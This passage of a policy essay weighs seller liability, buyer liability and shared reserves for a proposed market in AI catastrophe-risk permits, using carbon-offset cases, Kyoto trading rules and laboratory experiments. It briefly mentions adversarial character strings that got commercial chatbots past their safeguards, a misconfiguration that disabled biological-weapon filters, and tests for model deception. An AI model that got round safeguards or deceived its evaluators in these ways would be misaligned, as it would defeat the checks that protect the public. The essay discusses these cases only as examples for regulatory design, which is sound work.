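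Buyers could avoid the risk by paying more for "golden" credits, for which the seller was liable. These cost 8 to 11 percent more than ordinary credits, or 0.80 to 1.10 dollars more per credit, according to The Climate Trust's *Liability shift for forestry credits expected to have minimal market effect*, an article written around the time of the change.

That premium makes sense for a buyer that expects to lose about one credit in ten, if replacing a credit costs about as much as buying it did. CARB later canceled about one in 325, even by the Environmental Defense Fund's higher figure. Buyers may have overestimated the risk in a new market. They may also have been paying to avoid months of frozen credits and the trouble of finding replacements, or have expected replacements to cost more.

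The premium was less clear for forest credits. The Climate Trust quotes Sean Carney, a forest carbon developer, who said most people already traded them as if the buyer were liable, because everyone knew the change was coming. Another reason may have been that a guarantee is worthless if the seller can't pay. Large buyers often preferred a lower price to a promise from a seller with a weak credit rating.

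Buyers could also shift the cost to the seller, through a standard contract that kept the seller liable, or to an insurer, Parhelion, which sold cover against cancellation. The legal rule still mattered, because CARB would pursue the buyer whatever the contract said, leaving the buyer to recover the money. B could likewise ask A to stay liable, but A might be unable to pay. In the earlier bankruptcy example, A had only 200 million dollars left, while replacing B's 200 permits at the doubled price would cost 400 million.

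### Credits for fuel that nobody made

American refiners fared much worse with fuel credits. The US Renewable Fuel Standard requires refiners and fuel importers to supply a certain amount of renewable fuel each year. They prove it with credits called Renewable Identification Numbers, or RINs, which a producer creates when it makes a batch of fuel such as biodiesel. A refiner can buy the credits without buying the fuel.

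Between November 2011 and April 2012, EPA accused three companies of creating about 140 million credits for biodiesel they never made. Clean Green Fuel in Maryland accounted for 32 million, Absolute Fuels in Texas for 48 million and Green Diesel, also in Texas, for 60 million. Rodney Hailey, who ran Clean Green Fuel, went to prison for twelve and a half years.

The refiners that had used these credits were victims of the fraud, but EPA also treated them as violators. Under its rules, an invalid credit didn't count, even if the user believed in good faith that it was valid. The refiners had to replace the credits and pay penalties. They complained that EPA itself had registered the fraudulent producers.

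Refiners bought the credits even though a visit to the supposed factory would have exposed the worst of the fraud, which should have made this an ideal case for buyer liability. Afterwards, many of them protected themselves by buying only from large, well-known producers, so small producers had trouble selling valid credits.

EPA responded in 2014 with a voluntary quality assurance programme. Independent auditors approved by EPA check a producer's plant, raw materials and records, then verify its credits. If a verified credit turns out to be invalid, a user that didn't know about the problem can avoid a civil penalty. The producer must still replace the credit, and if it doesn't, the user must. For a type of verified credit that EPA allowed temporarily, the auditor had to replace it if the producer didn't.

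Auditors can miss fraud too. In 2017, EPA moved to bar the auditor Genscape because it had verified tens of millions of fraudulent credits from two producers. Still, the programme sensibly does not punish honest users for a lie they couldn't detect, though they may have to help make up the missing fuel. Likewise, if B has to replace A's permits, it should owe one permit for each one cancelled and pay a penalty only if it misses the deadline or knew that A's declaration was false.

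### Cancelling the 200 permits A sold

Under California's rule, the regulator in the example would cancel all 200 permits A sold, because none of them was spare at the revised risk of 400. B would then have six months to replace them.

This still leaves 100 of the 300 missing permits uncovered, because the regulator can't charge buyers for more permits than they bought. With a larger revision, buyer liability covers a smaller share of the shortfall.

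| Revised risk of A's model | Shortfall | Covered by cancelling permits A sold | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| 300 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 200 | 700 |

In the first row, the regulator would cancel three quarters of the permits A sold. If A had sold 120 permits to B and 80 to another developer, B would replace 90 and the other developer would replace 60.

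Buyer liability is more useful when A can cover part of the shortfall. In the bankruptcy example, A supplied 125 permits, including its deposit, and B's 200 would be enough for the remaining 175. But charging B first, as California does with users of offset credits, would let A keep the money from the sale unless B recovered it in court.

Buyers would pay A less if they thought they might have to replace its permits. Suppose they think that one seller in ten has made a declaration as wrong as A's, but can't tell which one. If a permit normally sells for 1 million dollars, they would pay 900,000. A would still get 180 million dollars, instead of 200 million, for 200 permits that it needed itself. A careful developer selling 200 permits would lose the same 20 million even though its declaration was accurate. The discount discourages understatement only if buyers can tell accurate declarations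 from wrong ones.

A newcomer's permits would also sell for less than those of a developer with a long record of accurate declarations, as credits from small biodiesel producers did. Even a newcomer with a safe model might struggle to sell its spare permits at all. In principle, the regulator could learn from the price differences which declarations the industry distrusts, but the premium for golden credits suggests that prices can greatly exaggerate the danger.

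Freezing permits would do more damage than freezing offset credits. California let companies use offsets for at most 8 percent of what they owed, so most could meet their deadlines without the frozen ones. B got all 200 of its permits from A. If the panel had opened its investigation before B surrendered them, B would have had to buy 200 more or withdraw its own model, perhaps because of a false alarm. A better rule would stop B from reselling the permits but let it surrender them on time, and require B to replace them if the panel confirmed the problem.

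### Could a rival inspect the model?

The main argument for buyer liability is that buyers will check what they buy. AI developers could plausibly do this, because they are among the few organisations with the staff and computing power to test a rival's frontier model properly. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's publicly released models for signs of misalignment and published the results. Each relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

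But they did this voluntarily and without handing over the models' weights. To judge whether A's risk is really 100 in a million, B would need to know about A's training, internal safeguards and failed tests, which are among the things A most wants to hide from a competitor. Competition authorities might also object to such close contact between rivals.

Inspection also makes sense only for large purchases. If B buys 200 permits and sees a one-in-ten chance of having to replace them all, it expects to lose 20 million dollars, so a test costing 2 million could be worthwhile. A firm buying five permits expects to lose only half a million, so it would rely on A's reputation or hope that someone else had tested the model. It would be cheaper for A to pay for one thorough audit that every buyer could use, similar to EPA's programme. California's rule about different staff would be useful because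 AI evaluation is a small field, and the same people might otherwise check the same model twice under different employers.

B's own interests are a bigger problem. Before the purchase, B gains by making A's model look dangerous, because that lowers the price and might hurt a competitor. Once B has surrendered the permits, reporting a serious flaw in A's model would force B to replace 200 permits at a cost of 200 million dollars. Buyer liability therefore gives one of the few outsiders able to find the flaw a strong reason to keep quiet. The regulator could reduce this problem by requiring B to send its test results to the expert panel before the sale, and by making B replace fewer permits if it reports a flaw that nobody else had found.

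## Developer or buyer: evidence from theory and laboratory markets

California shows how a regulator can hold buyers liable, but not whether doing so makes sellers more honest. Economists and lawyers debated this question around 2000, when governments were writing the trading rules for the Kyoto Protocol, and some tested their ideas in laboratory markets. Most of this work concerns sellers that cheat on purpose and that no court can punish. Developer A made an honest mistake and answers to a regulator in its own country, so the results don't apply directly to its case.

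### Countries that sell too much

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty, gave each of 39 mostly industrialised countries a greenhouse gas budget for 2008 to 2012. A country that expected to emit less than its budget could sell the difference. Nordhaus, Danish and colleagues (2000), in *International Emissions Trading Rules as a Compliance Tool*, define overselling as selling permits that a country will later need for its own emissions. A country with 100 permits that sells 20 and then emits 95 has oversold by 15.

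Countries could easily oversell permits by accident, because they would be selling them up to five years before they knew their total emissions. A UN official thought that submitting and reviewing a single year's figures might take 38 months. Extreme weather or a war late in the period could also push emissions up. Or a government short of money could oversell on purpose and deal with the consequences after 2012.

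Nordhaus and colleagues doubted that penalties would work well in either case. A penalty due after 2012 had to be very large to outweigh money that a cheat had received as early as 2008. Countries that had made honest mistakes would think such a penalty unfair, and any country could leave the treaty with a year's notice. The US market for sulphur dioxide had none of these problems. Monitors measured each source's emissions as they happened, firms had to settle up every year, and anyone who knowingly broke the rules could go to prison for up to five years.

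Negotiators considered seven rules. The simplest kept all permits valid and penalized only the seller. Another would have cancelled every permit sold by a country that missed its target, however small the miss. A compromise called the trigger began with seller liability, but once someone questioned a country's compliance, anyone who later bought its permits did so at their own risk. Developing countries proposed banning sales until the period was over and each country knew what it had to spare. That wouldn't work for risk permits, since assessors might still be revising the estimate for A's model years later.

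In 2001, at a conference in Marrakesh, governments chose seller liability. A country that exceeded its budget would lose 1.3 permits from its next budget for each one it was short. Countries also had to keep a minimum number of permits unsold.

### When it makes no difference who pays

In the simplest theory, it doesn't matter whether buyers or sellers are liable. In the earlier example, buyers who expected to replace one permit in ten paid $900,000 for each instead of $1 million, which left $100,000 for replacements. If sellers have to replace failed permits instead and expect the same failure rate, buyers pay the full $1 million and sellers expect to spend $100,000 of it on replacements. Either way, a permit costs the buyer $1 million and earns the seller $900,000.

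Rehdanz and Tol (2002), in *On National and International Trade in Greenhouse Gas Emission Permits*, seem to find otherwise. In their model, a buying country and a selling country have to cut emissions by $T_b$ and $T_s$. They make cuts of $R_b$ and $R_s$ at home and trade $P$ permits. Under buyer liability, the buyer expects a fraction $p$ of its permits to fail, so it needs

$$R_b + (1-p)P \geq T_b$$

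Under seller liability, the seller cuts its emissions by an extra fraction $\mu$ for each permit it sells, to be safe:

$$R_s - (1+\mu)P \geq T_s$$

Rehdanz and Tol set both $p$ and $\mu$ to 25 percent. They find that buyer liability restricts trade more and that the buying country always prefers seller liability. But the two formulas apply the 25 percent differently. With buyer liability, four permits count as three, so the seller has to cut 1.33 tonnes for every tonne the buyer can use, compared with 1.25 tonnes under seller liability. If $\mu$ were a third instead of a quarter, both rules would cost each country the same.

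Liability therefore matters when buyers and sellers differ in what they know, what they can pay or whether anyone can punish them. Rehdanz and Tol also summarise two studies from 2001 that address such differences. Zhong Xiang Zhang expected buyer liability to split the market, because buyers would prefer permits from countries likely to comply. Higher transaction costs might also reduce trade. Under seller liability, all permits are equally good and transaction costs are low, but only a serious penalty will stop sellers from overselling. Erik Haites and Fanny Missfeldt calculated that the penalty had to be at least 2.3 times the expected permit price.

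On its own, a penalty of that size would deter a seller that saw at least a 43 percent chance of having to pay it. That threat was hard to make credible to a country that could leave the treaty. A regulator with power over a domestic AI developer would find it much easier to make the threat credible.

### Letting buyers do the policing

Raustiala and Keohane (2009), in *Toward a Post-Kyoto Climate Change Architecture*, argued that the treaty after Kyoto should make buyers liable, because nobody can enforce liability against a powerful country. The political scientist David Victor had made a similar case in 2001. Raustiala and Keohane expected the sellers to be in countries such as China, Russia and India, and the buyers to be companies in democracies with reliable courts. An American court could make a power company replace invalid permits, but no international body could make China do so.

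In Raustiala and Keohane's scheme, assessors would compare each country's emissions with its cap every year. If a country had sold permits that it needed itself, all the permits sold from that country for that year would lose the same share of their value, whichever company had sold them. They call this "jurisdiction equality". Suppose developers in one country sold 1,000 risk permits abroad, and the country turned out to need 300 of them. Each permit sold would then count as 0.7 of a permit, including those from developers whose risk estimates were right.

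Raustiala and Keohane accept this unfairness because it would give careful companies a reason to press their government to control the careless ones. Buyers also wouldn't have to investigate thousands of obscure sellers, and would pay less for permits from an unreliable country, as investors do for its bonds. A country that hoped to sell permits for many years would want to protect its reputation.

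They also argue that buyer liability would make sellers more open. Under seller liability, a seller gains by obstructing assessors, because it probably won't be punished without proof. If buyers are liable instead, obstruction makes them suspicious and lowers the price of the seller's permits. This would be an advantage for AI, where a developer may prefer not to look for evidence that its model is dangerous.

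A single country's bad permits could leave buyers in several others short. Raustiala and Keohane worry more that buyers with heavy losses would persuade their own governments to relax the rules or compensate them. Even buyers that are easy to take to court may be good at lobbying. Canada's record supports Raustiala and Keohane's worry. It was one of the democracies they expected to buy permits, but in 2011 it announced that it was leaving the Kyoto Protocol, when meeting its target would have meant buying a great many.

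### Three experiments

In a laboratory market, volunteers trade for real money under rules that the experimenter can change. *Buyer Liability and Voluntary Inspections in International Greenhouse Gas Emissions Trading* (Cason, 2003) describes one in which the buyer was always liable. Traders could spend money to make their promised emissions cuts more likely to happen, and if a seller's cuts failed, the buyer couldn't use the permits. In half the sessions, buyers couldn't see how much a seller had spent. In the other half, sellers could invite a free and perfectly accurate inspection, which made the amount public.

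When inspections were available, traders invested significantly more in reliability, and the market achieved more of the possible gains from trade. Permits without an inspection usually sold at a substantial discount, so sellers made more money if they were reliable and could prove it. This is good evidence that inspection helps when buyers are liable, but the experiment didn't test whether buyer liability is better than seller liability.

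Robert Godby and Jason Shogren compared buyer and seller liability directly in 2008. Cason (2010) reviews their experiment alongside his own in *What Can Laboratory Experiments Teach Us About Emissions Permit Market Design?* Sellers in Godby and Shogren's experiment couldn't invite inspections, but they could build a reputation because trading continued for an unknown number of rounds. Reputation wasn't enough to make buyer liability work. Prices and trading volumes were much lower than under seller liability, and the market often failed. This counts against Raustiala and Keohane's scheme, which depends on reputation, although it would also have annual assessments.

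Cason had seen something similar in his own sessions without inspections. He tentatively suggests that credible inspection explains why buyer liability did well in his experiment and badly in theirs, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

*Emissions Trading Experiments* (Kusakawa and Saijo, 2002) reports 18 sessions held in 2001 with 90 students recruited at Osaka University, who earned 143 dollars on average. Each group of ten played countries with Kyoto targets in two sessions under the same rules. Each year, the students had to choose that year's emissions cuts and invest in equipment for the next year's cuts before they knew what permits would cost.

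Under seller liability, permits stayed valid whatever the seller did. Under buyer liability, students traded promises to deliver permits at the end. Kusakawa and Saijo tried two versions of this rule. In the "country-first" version, sellers had to deliver the permits they had promised before covering their own emissions. In the "Kyoto-first" version, sellers covered their own emissions first, and buyers got whatever was left. A student who missed the emissions target paid 250 for each missing permit, nearly four times the price that theory predicted, but paid nothing for breaking a promise to a buyer.

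The table shows the results of the six sessions under each rule, with efficiency as a percentage of the possible gains from trade. A negative figure means the group lost money overall.

| Rule | Average efficiency | Lowest and highest | Sessions in which total emissions exceeded the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller liability | 32% | −19% and 60% | 0 |
| Buyer liability, country-first | 33% | 15% and 57% | 1 |
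| Buyer liability, Kyoto-first | 10% | −22% and 38% | 1 |

Kyoto-first was significantly less efficient than country-first, and significantly more countries went bankrupt on purpose. A student could keep enough permits to avoid the penalty and sell promises they didn't intend to honor. In one session, four countries did this, and the price of their promises fell almost to zero about halfway through. Russia's promises kept their value because it had started with more permits than it needed. Trades in that session were secret, so buyers couldn't easily tell who was overselling, and many made expensive emissions cuts of their own instead. But deliberate bankruptcies were not significantly rarer when every trade was public.

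Seller liability and country-first were about equally efficient on average, although results under seller liability varied more. The last column would matter more to a regulator worried about catastrophe, but it is weak evidence about liability. Kusakawa and Saijo attribute both breaches of the cap to students who expected low prices and invested too little, rather than to broken promises.

They rightly call their findings tentative. Six sessions per rule is very few, and the sessions aren't independent, because the same ten students played two of them. Students may also behave differently from managers. Cason describes another experiment in which people told to imagine running a power station reported their emissions less truthfully than people who got neutral instructions. The difference in wording had as large an effect as doubling the audit rate from 25 to 50 percent.

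Even so, the difference between the two versions of buyer liability is useful for risk permits. A started with 300 permits and sold 200 to B, but its model turned out to need 400. Under Kyoto-first, A's model would use up all 300 and B would get nothing for its purchase, just as if the regulator cancelled A's permits after the sale. Under country-first, B would keep its 200 permits, and A would have 100 for its model and owe the other 300, just as under developer liability. The version that did worst is therefore the one that takes B's permits away, although A would have less reason to oversell if it also had to compensate B.

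### One regulator and a handful of rivals

Together, the theory and the experiments suggest that buyer liability works best when nobody can punish the sellers, inspection is cheap, and buyers can judge quality and choose among many sellers. A domestic market in risk permits would probably meet none of these conditions very well.

The regulator could fine A, stop it from selling permits or order it to withdraw its model. Raustiala and Keohane themselves point out that sellers are liable in the US sulphur dioxide market, where compliance reached 100 percent in 2006. Cason says that a regulator with authority over both sides can treat the buyer's permits as valid and penalise the seller. The case for charging B then applies mainly when the developer can't pay, or is so important to the government that nobody dares to punish it.

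The answer may differ if B buys permits from a developer in another country. Rehdanz and Tol suggest that the buyer's regulator could accept foreign permits only if the seller's regulator enforces its rules properly. B would then have good reason to check which country its permits came from, which is much easier than checking a rival's model.

Quality was easy to see in Cason's experiment because reliability depended on an amount of money that an inspector could report exactly. An inspector of an AI model can confirm that A ran the tests it described and that its filters are switched on, but not that the risk is 100 in a million. Inspecting a frontier model would also be expensive and would expose secrets that A wants to keep from B.

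Experience wouldn't help buyers much either. Assessors count the emissions of a country that sells carbon permits every year, so after ten years buyers know a lot about it. But a model with a yearly catastrophe risk of 100 in a million has a 99.9 percent chance of getting through ten years without one, and a model with a risk of 400 in a million has a 99.6 percent chance, so ten safe years would barely distinguish them. A developer could build a reputation only by making declarations that stood up to later testing.

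With few sellers, buyers would also struggle to protect themselves. Raustiala and Keohane expected them to buy a few extra permits in case some lost value. This works if a small share of every seller's permits fails, but A's would all fail together. If B had bought 220 permits from A instead of 200, it would have lost all 220. Buying 50 from each of four developers would be safer, but there might not be four with permits to spare. If they all relied on the same flawed test, their permits could fail together too, leaving B with nowhere to buy replacements.

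Finally, the buyers in these experiments didn't compete with the sellers in another business, whereas B and A both sell AI models. B might exaggerate A's risk before it buys and hide it afterwards. Competition could also help, because Raustiala and Keohane expect buyers to watch each other. A developer that paid extra for reliable permits would have reason to expose a rival using cheap, doubtful ones. But a few developers could just as easily agree to leave each other alone, or jointly press the regulator to ignore a shortfall that affected several of them.

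### When the seller doesn't know either

The students who went bankrupt on purpose knew they were overselling. In Cason's experiment, a seller could invest in reliability and still be unlucky, which is closer to an honest error, but each seller knew how much it had invested. Developer A may sincerely believe its estimate of 100, in which case it has no hidden information for the market to reveal.

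This weakens the incentive to invite inspectors. Suppose that one declaration in ten is wrong, and an inspection catches half of the wrong ones without any false alarms. If buyers are liable, A's permits sell for 900,000 dollars each before an inspection. A has a 95 percent chance of passing. Buyers would then think there was about a 5 percent chance of an error and pay roughly 947,000. If A fails, nobody buys its permits. On average, A gets

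$$0.95 \times 947{,}000 + 0.05 \times 0 \approx 900{,}000$$

which is what it would have got anyway.

A seller that knew its declaration was right would be certain to pass the inspection and gain 47,000 dollars per permit. One that knew it was wrong would have only a 50 percent chance of passing, so it would avoid the inspection. Differences like this encourage reliable sellers to seek inspection. An honest but uncertain developer gains nothing on average and has to pay for the inspection. Regulators should therefore make inspections compulsory instead of relying on the permit price to encourage them.

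Neither liability rule can deter an error that nobody knows about. Either rule can only encourage someone to look harder for errors, and A can look much harder than B.

Negotiators considered a trigger for Kyoto that would limit buyer liability to cases where the buyer had some warning. Until the expert panel announces an investigation, B normally has no reason to think that A's declaration is wrong, so the permits B has bought by then should stay valid. Anyone who buys from A after the announcement knows the risk and can ask for a lower price. If A had sold 150 permits before the announcement and 50 afterwards, B would be liable for at most 50.

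But a false alarm would make A's remaining permits hard to sell even if its declaration was right. The regulator should require some evidence before it opens an investigation and give the panel a short deadline. If the panel clears A, buyers should no longer be liable for the permits they bought in the meantime.

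## Charging a common reserve

Sometimes neither Developer A nor Developer B can fairly supply the missing permits. A may be bankrupt, and B may have bought its permits long before anyone doubted them. The regulator can then cancel permits from a common reserve, which spreads the loss across all developers.

The simplest way to fill the reserve is to hold back part of the supply. In the example market, the regulator might release 910 of the 1,000 permits and keep 90. It must not create the 90 on top of the 1,000. If it did, cancelling them after an upward revision would cover the permits owed, but the real risk would stay above the cap.

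The regulator could instead take a share of the permits in every sale. At 10 percent, A would have given up 20 permits when it sold 200 to B. But a developer that uses all its permits for its own model would contribute nothing, even though its estimate could be just as wrong. A levy on every permit issued would collect from that developer too.

If each year has its own limit, the regulator should cancel any permits left in the reserve and hold back another 90 the next year, because carrying over the unused permits would allow a risk of 1,090. If the budget is cumulative, the regulator can keep them. Either way, developers pay for the reserve even if every declaration is right, because 90 permits worth 1 million dollars each, or 90 million dollars in total, go unused.

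### California's reserve for lost forests

California's Forest Buffer Account is a reserve like this for forest offset credits. The carbon behind those credits is supposed to stay out of the air for 100 years, but trees can burn or die sooner, so each project puts some of its credits into the account, based on its risks. *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized* (Badgley et al., 2022) lists the rates under the state's 2015 rules.

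| Risk | Share of the project's credits |
|---|---|
| Wildfire | 2 to 4 percent, with a lower rate for owners who actively reduce the danger |
| Disease and insects | 3 percent |
| Wind, ice, floods and other natural disasters | 3 percent |
| Bankruptcy, excess logging and other financial or management problems | 1 to 9 percent |

The account covers unintentional losses, which are those outside the owner's control. After a fire, the owner has 23 months to survey the damage, and the state then cancels one credit from the account for each tonne lost, up to the number the project earned. Any credit in the account can cover any kind of unintentional loss. If the loss is intentional, such as when an owner fells the trees, the owner has to replace the credits. The table includes its last row partly because an owner might be unable to do so. In 2018, a bankrupt power company in California's carbon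 market was released from its emissions debt in court.

A risk-permit reserve could make the same distinction, covering honest errors but not concealment. Concealment would be harder to verify than a forest fire, though, because a wrong estimate looks the same whether or not the developer knew it was wrong. The regulator would need the register of tests to tell concealment from honest error.

### Is the account running out?

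By January 2022, projects had contributed 31 million credits to the reserve, about 6 million of them to cover wildfire. Badgley and colleagues used satellite maps of burnt areas to estimate losses that the state had not yet processed. Including two fires the state had already processed, they put total wildfire losses at between 5.7 and 6.8 million credits. Fires had therefore used up at least 95 percent of the wildfire credits in less than ten years, although those credits were meant to last a century.

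Disease could be as bad. Sudden oak death kills tanoak, a tree that grows in 20 of the projects. If it killed half the tanoak in the ten coolest projects, which suit the disease best, the loss would be 4.7 million credits, or 82 percent of the credits set aside for all diseases and insects. If it killed 80 percent of the tanoak in all 20, the loss would be 9.1 million credits, or 159 percent. These are scenarios rather than forecasts, but the disease had already reached one project, and all 20 were within 50 kilometres of a confirmed case.

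Badgley (2025), in *California's forest offset program has a reporting problem*, estimates that wildfire has used up almost 40 percent of the account, about twice the share set aside for it. Wu, Badgley and colleagues (2026), in *Forest carbon protocols underestimate climate-driven carbon loss risks*, combined forest surveys, satellite data and models of future disturbance. They found that the account was too small by a factor of 6.3 on average, with a range of 2.2 to 8.0.

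The account still held 27.9 million credits on July 2, 2026, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Linked California and Québec Cap-and-Invest Programs Compliance Instrument Report* (2026). New projects keep adding credits, but they also add forests that can burn. The published balance can also lag years behind the losses. A fire in September 2020 apparently destroyed an Oregon project called Warm Springs, and five years later California still hadn't deducted the loss. Badgley estimates that deducting it would have shrunk the account by about 10 percent. A permit regulator should subtract the number of permits it expects a claim to take as soon as the expert panel opens an investigation, just as insurers set money aside for claims they haven't settled.

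Badly set contribution rates explain much of the shortage. Badgley and colleagues found no published analysis behind the rates, which may have been educated guesses. Forests in upstate New York and in the dry West have the same contribution rates for wildfire risk, so owners of fire-prone forests contribute too little for their risk. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *An Empirical Approach to Quantifying Forest Carbon Risks* describes a draft tool for the Paris Agreement's carbon credits that would fix this by varying the rates by location.

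California also measures contributions against the wrong total. Owners contribute a share of the credits they earn, which are mostly for carbon above a regional baseline, but a fire can destroy all the carbon on the site. In a sample of 74 projects, contributions came to about 17 percent of the credits but only 4.5 percent of the carbon that could be lost. A levy on permit sales would have a similar flaw, because A's contribution would depend on the 200 permits it sold, while its shortfall depends on how much it understated the whole model's risk.

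### Quebec's smaller account

Quebec keeps a reserve, the Environmental Integrity Account, to cover invalid credits. Under the rules it adopted in the market's early years, the government puts 3 percent of each project's credits into the account. If credits later prove invalid, the firm behind the project has to replace them. If it doesn't, the government cancels credits from the account, and companies that used the invalid ones owe nothing, whereas a refinery in California would have had to replace them itself.

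The account held 64,039 offset credits in July 2026, or 2.8 percent of the 2.3 million that Quebec has issued, which fits the 3 percent rule. But Quebec amended its regulation again in 2026, so anyone copying the rule should check the current text.

Quebec's account is also much too small to show how well a reserve covers a large error. The 88,955 credits that California cancelled over one day of mishandled brine would have emptied it. And California issued 96 percent of the offsets that Quebec's emitters used from 2013 to 2023, according to ICAP, an international forum of governments with carbon markets.

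### Ten models and one discovery

How large a reserve needs to be depends on whether estimates go wrong separately or together. Suppose there are ten models, each with a 10 percent chance of a revision that requires 30 more permits. If the revisions are independent, the probability that exactly $k$ models need more permits is

$$P(k) = \binom{10}{k}\, 0.1^k \times 0.9^{10-k}$$

The last column shows the opposite extreme, in which a single discovery would raise all ten estimates.

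| Models revised | Permits needed | Probability if independent | Probability if one discovery raises all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 34.9% | 90% |
| 1 | 30 | 38.7% | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 19.4% | 0 |
| 3 | 90 | 5.7% | 0 |
| 4 to 9 | 120 to 270 | 1.3% | 0 |
| 10 | 300 | One in ten billion | 10% |

The average need is 30 permits in both cases. With independent revisions, a reserve of 90 is enough about 98.7 percent of the time. With a shared discovery, it is enough 90 percent of the time and otherwise falls 210 permits short. The average shortfall is 0.4 permits with independent revisions and 21 with a shared discovery.

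Adding more models helps only if their errors are independent. With 100 models that each have a 10 percent chance of a 3-permit revision, a reserve of 60 permits would be enough 99.9 percent of the time. If one discovery would trigger all 100 revisions, the regulator would still need 300.

Even a small shared risk makes shortfalls larger and more likely. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of a discovery that raises all ten estimates, and separate errors keep each model's total chance of revision at 10 percent. The chance that a reserve of 90 permits runs out doubles from 1.3 to 2.6 percent, and the average uncovered shortfall rises tenfold, to more than 4 permits.

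It makes more sense to size the reserve for independent errors and deal with a discovery that affects many models at once in other ways, such as withdrawing the worst models or reducing the following year's supply. To cover such a discovery from the reserve, the regulator would have to hold back 300 permits, and developers would lose nearly a third of the supply every year to prepare for an event that happens once a decade.

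Developers also have to refill the reserve. If the regulator can carry permits over, contributions of 3 percent of the supply would match average claims of 30 permits a year. If a bad year emptied the reserve, doubling the rate to 6 percent would restore 90 permits in about three years. But after a shared discovery, the developers refilling the reserve are themselves short of permits.

### Which discoveries would be shared?

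Nobody has enough data to estimate how closely the risks of different AI models are linked. Still, some kinds of bad news would clearly affect more models than others.

A flaw in a common type of safeguard could affect most of the industry. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used small open models to find strings of characters that made those models answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on commercial chatbots from OpenAI and Google, but rarely on Anthropic's. If all three companies had declared a low risk because of their safeguards, this finding could have raised some, but not all, of their risk estimates at once.

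By contrast, the setting that switched off Anthropic's biological-weapon filters for contractors was one company's mistake. It could have raised the estimates for several of Anthropic's models, but it was no reason to think Google's filters were off.

New tests are probably the greatest threat to a reserve. If evaluators learn to detect a kind of deception that earlier tests missed, they will run the new test on every model, and every revision that reflects real danger will count against the reserve. A change in the estimation method alone shouldn't draw on the reserve, because it applies only from the next compliance period. Outside changes that make models more dangerous, such as cheap new laboratory machines, would also raise many estimates on the same day.

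Climate change has done something similar to California's forests. UC Santa Barbara reports that Wu and colleagues project a wildfire loss over the next century in 10 percent of the country when their model leaves out climate change, and in 33 percent when it includes it. Thousands of separate fires would cause the damage, but climate change makes all of them more likely.

A regulator could prepare for discoveries that affect several models at once without knowing how likely they are. Each developer would list the safeguards and tests behind its declaration, and the regulator would add up the permits that depend on each one. If six of the ten models rely on the same kind of filter, a failure of that filter would require 180 permits, twice the reserve. Badgley and colleagues did something similar when they searched project records for tanoak trees and asked what would happen if the tanoak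 died.

### Collecting after the event

Members of a reserve can promise to pay if something goes wrong instead of contributing in advance, as American nuclear power companies do under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Operators buy about 500 million dollars of ordinary insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute, whichever plant failed. Each owes up to about 158 million dollars per reactor, plus a possible 5 percent surcharge, in yearly instalments of at most about 25 million. These payments, called retrospective premiums, would provide nearly 16 billion dollars in total. The scheme is untested because no accident has ever triggered them. Claims from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island came to only about 70 million dollars.

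In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes a similar rule for AI. If a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. He takes the idea from the funds American insurers use to pay a failed competitor's customers. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is, which the government could approximate from the developer's computing power, model size and AI revenue.

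Friedman's proposal is about money after a disaster, but the same principle would work for permits before one. In the earlier bankruptcy example, A supplied 125 of its 300 missing permits, counting its deposit, which left 175 still to be supplied. The other developers had declared a total risk of 900, of which B accounted for 200. If they shared the 175 in proportion to declared risk, B would supply 39 permits, far fewer than the 200 it would lose if the regulator cancelled everything it bought from A.

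This rule leaves no permits unused. But if developers have already surrendered all the permits for the year, they have to take the 175 from the next year's supply, so the rule can't keep the current year's risk under the cap. The rule also doesn't help when one discovery leaves every developer short. If ten equal developers are each 30 permits short, each owes 30 whether it covers its own shortfall or a tenth of the combined 300.

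Deciding how to divide the charge among developers is also hard. If the regulator used declared risk, as in the example, developers would have yet another reason to understate it. Computing power and revenue are harder to fake, but a charge based on them wouldn't fall if a developer took more care. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, criticises the government's nuclear indemnity fees for this reason. The fees depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator couldn't reduce them by running the plant more safely.

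Trout would instead have the government indemnify developers, promising to pay their liabilities in return for a compulsory fee on each large training run that reflects its risk. The government would set the fees by regularly surveying independent experts and the developers themselves about the chance of various disasters. To stop developers from lowering their own fees, it could ignore a developer's answers when calculating what that developer owes.

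The survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict what others will say, and the method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Part of the score is roughly

$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{share who gave the answer}}{\text{share people predicted}}\right)$$

Suppose respondents predict that 20 percent will call a model high-risk, and 35 percent do. Anyone who chose "high-risk" scores $\ln(0.35/0.20)$, or about 0.56, and everyone else scores about −0.21. In theory, honesty is the best strategy if respondents expect most others to be honest. Trout says the method needs more testing. The method also rewards experts for saying what they believe, even if it is false, so if they all trust the same flawed test, the survey results will contain the same mistake.

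A government guarantee would add little to a permit market. The government can always issue more permits, but that would only let the risk exceed the cap, and Trout concedes that governments couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe either. The survey is more useful because a regulator could use it to set each developer's contribution to the reserve, avoiding both California's guesswork and the incentive to understate risk.

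### Would a reserve make developers careless?

If other developers help cover the permits A owes for its mistakes, A has less reason to avoid those mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. With an 80 percent chance of discovery, a multiplier of 1.25 was enough to make understating unprofitable. If the reserve supplies three quarters of the permits owed in every case, the multiplier has to be four times as high, at 5.

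The best-known remedy is a deductible, a part of the loss that A bears itself. In the strictest version, A pays everything it can before the reserve pays anything. Friedman thinks this is probably the cleanest solution. It hardly changes A's incentives, because A could never have lost more than it had. Without a reserve, the public would bear the rest of the risk.

Friedman also warns that bankrupting a developer could be harmful if it was close to an important advance in safety, or if a less careful rival would buy its technology. In such cases, he suggests letting other firms pay earlier, but as a loan. The regulator could similarly cover A's 300 permits from the reserve and let A return them over several years. A would have to provide security, or it could go bankrupt later and leave the reserve empty.

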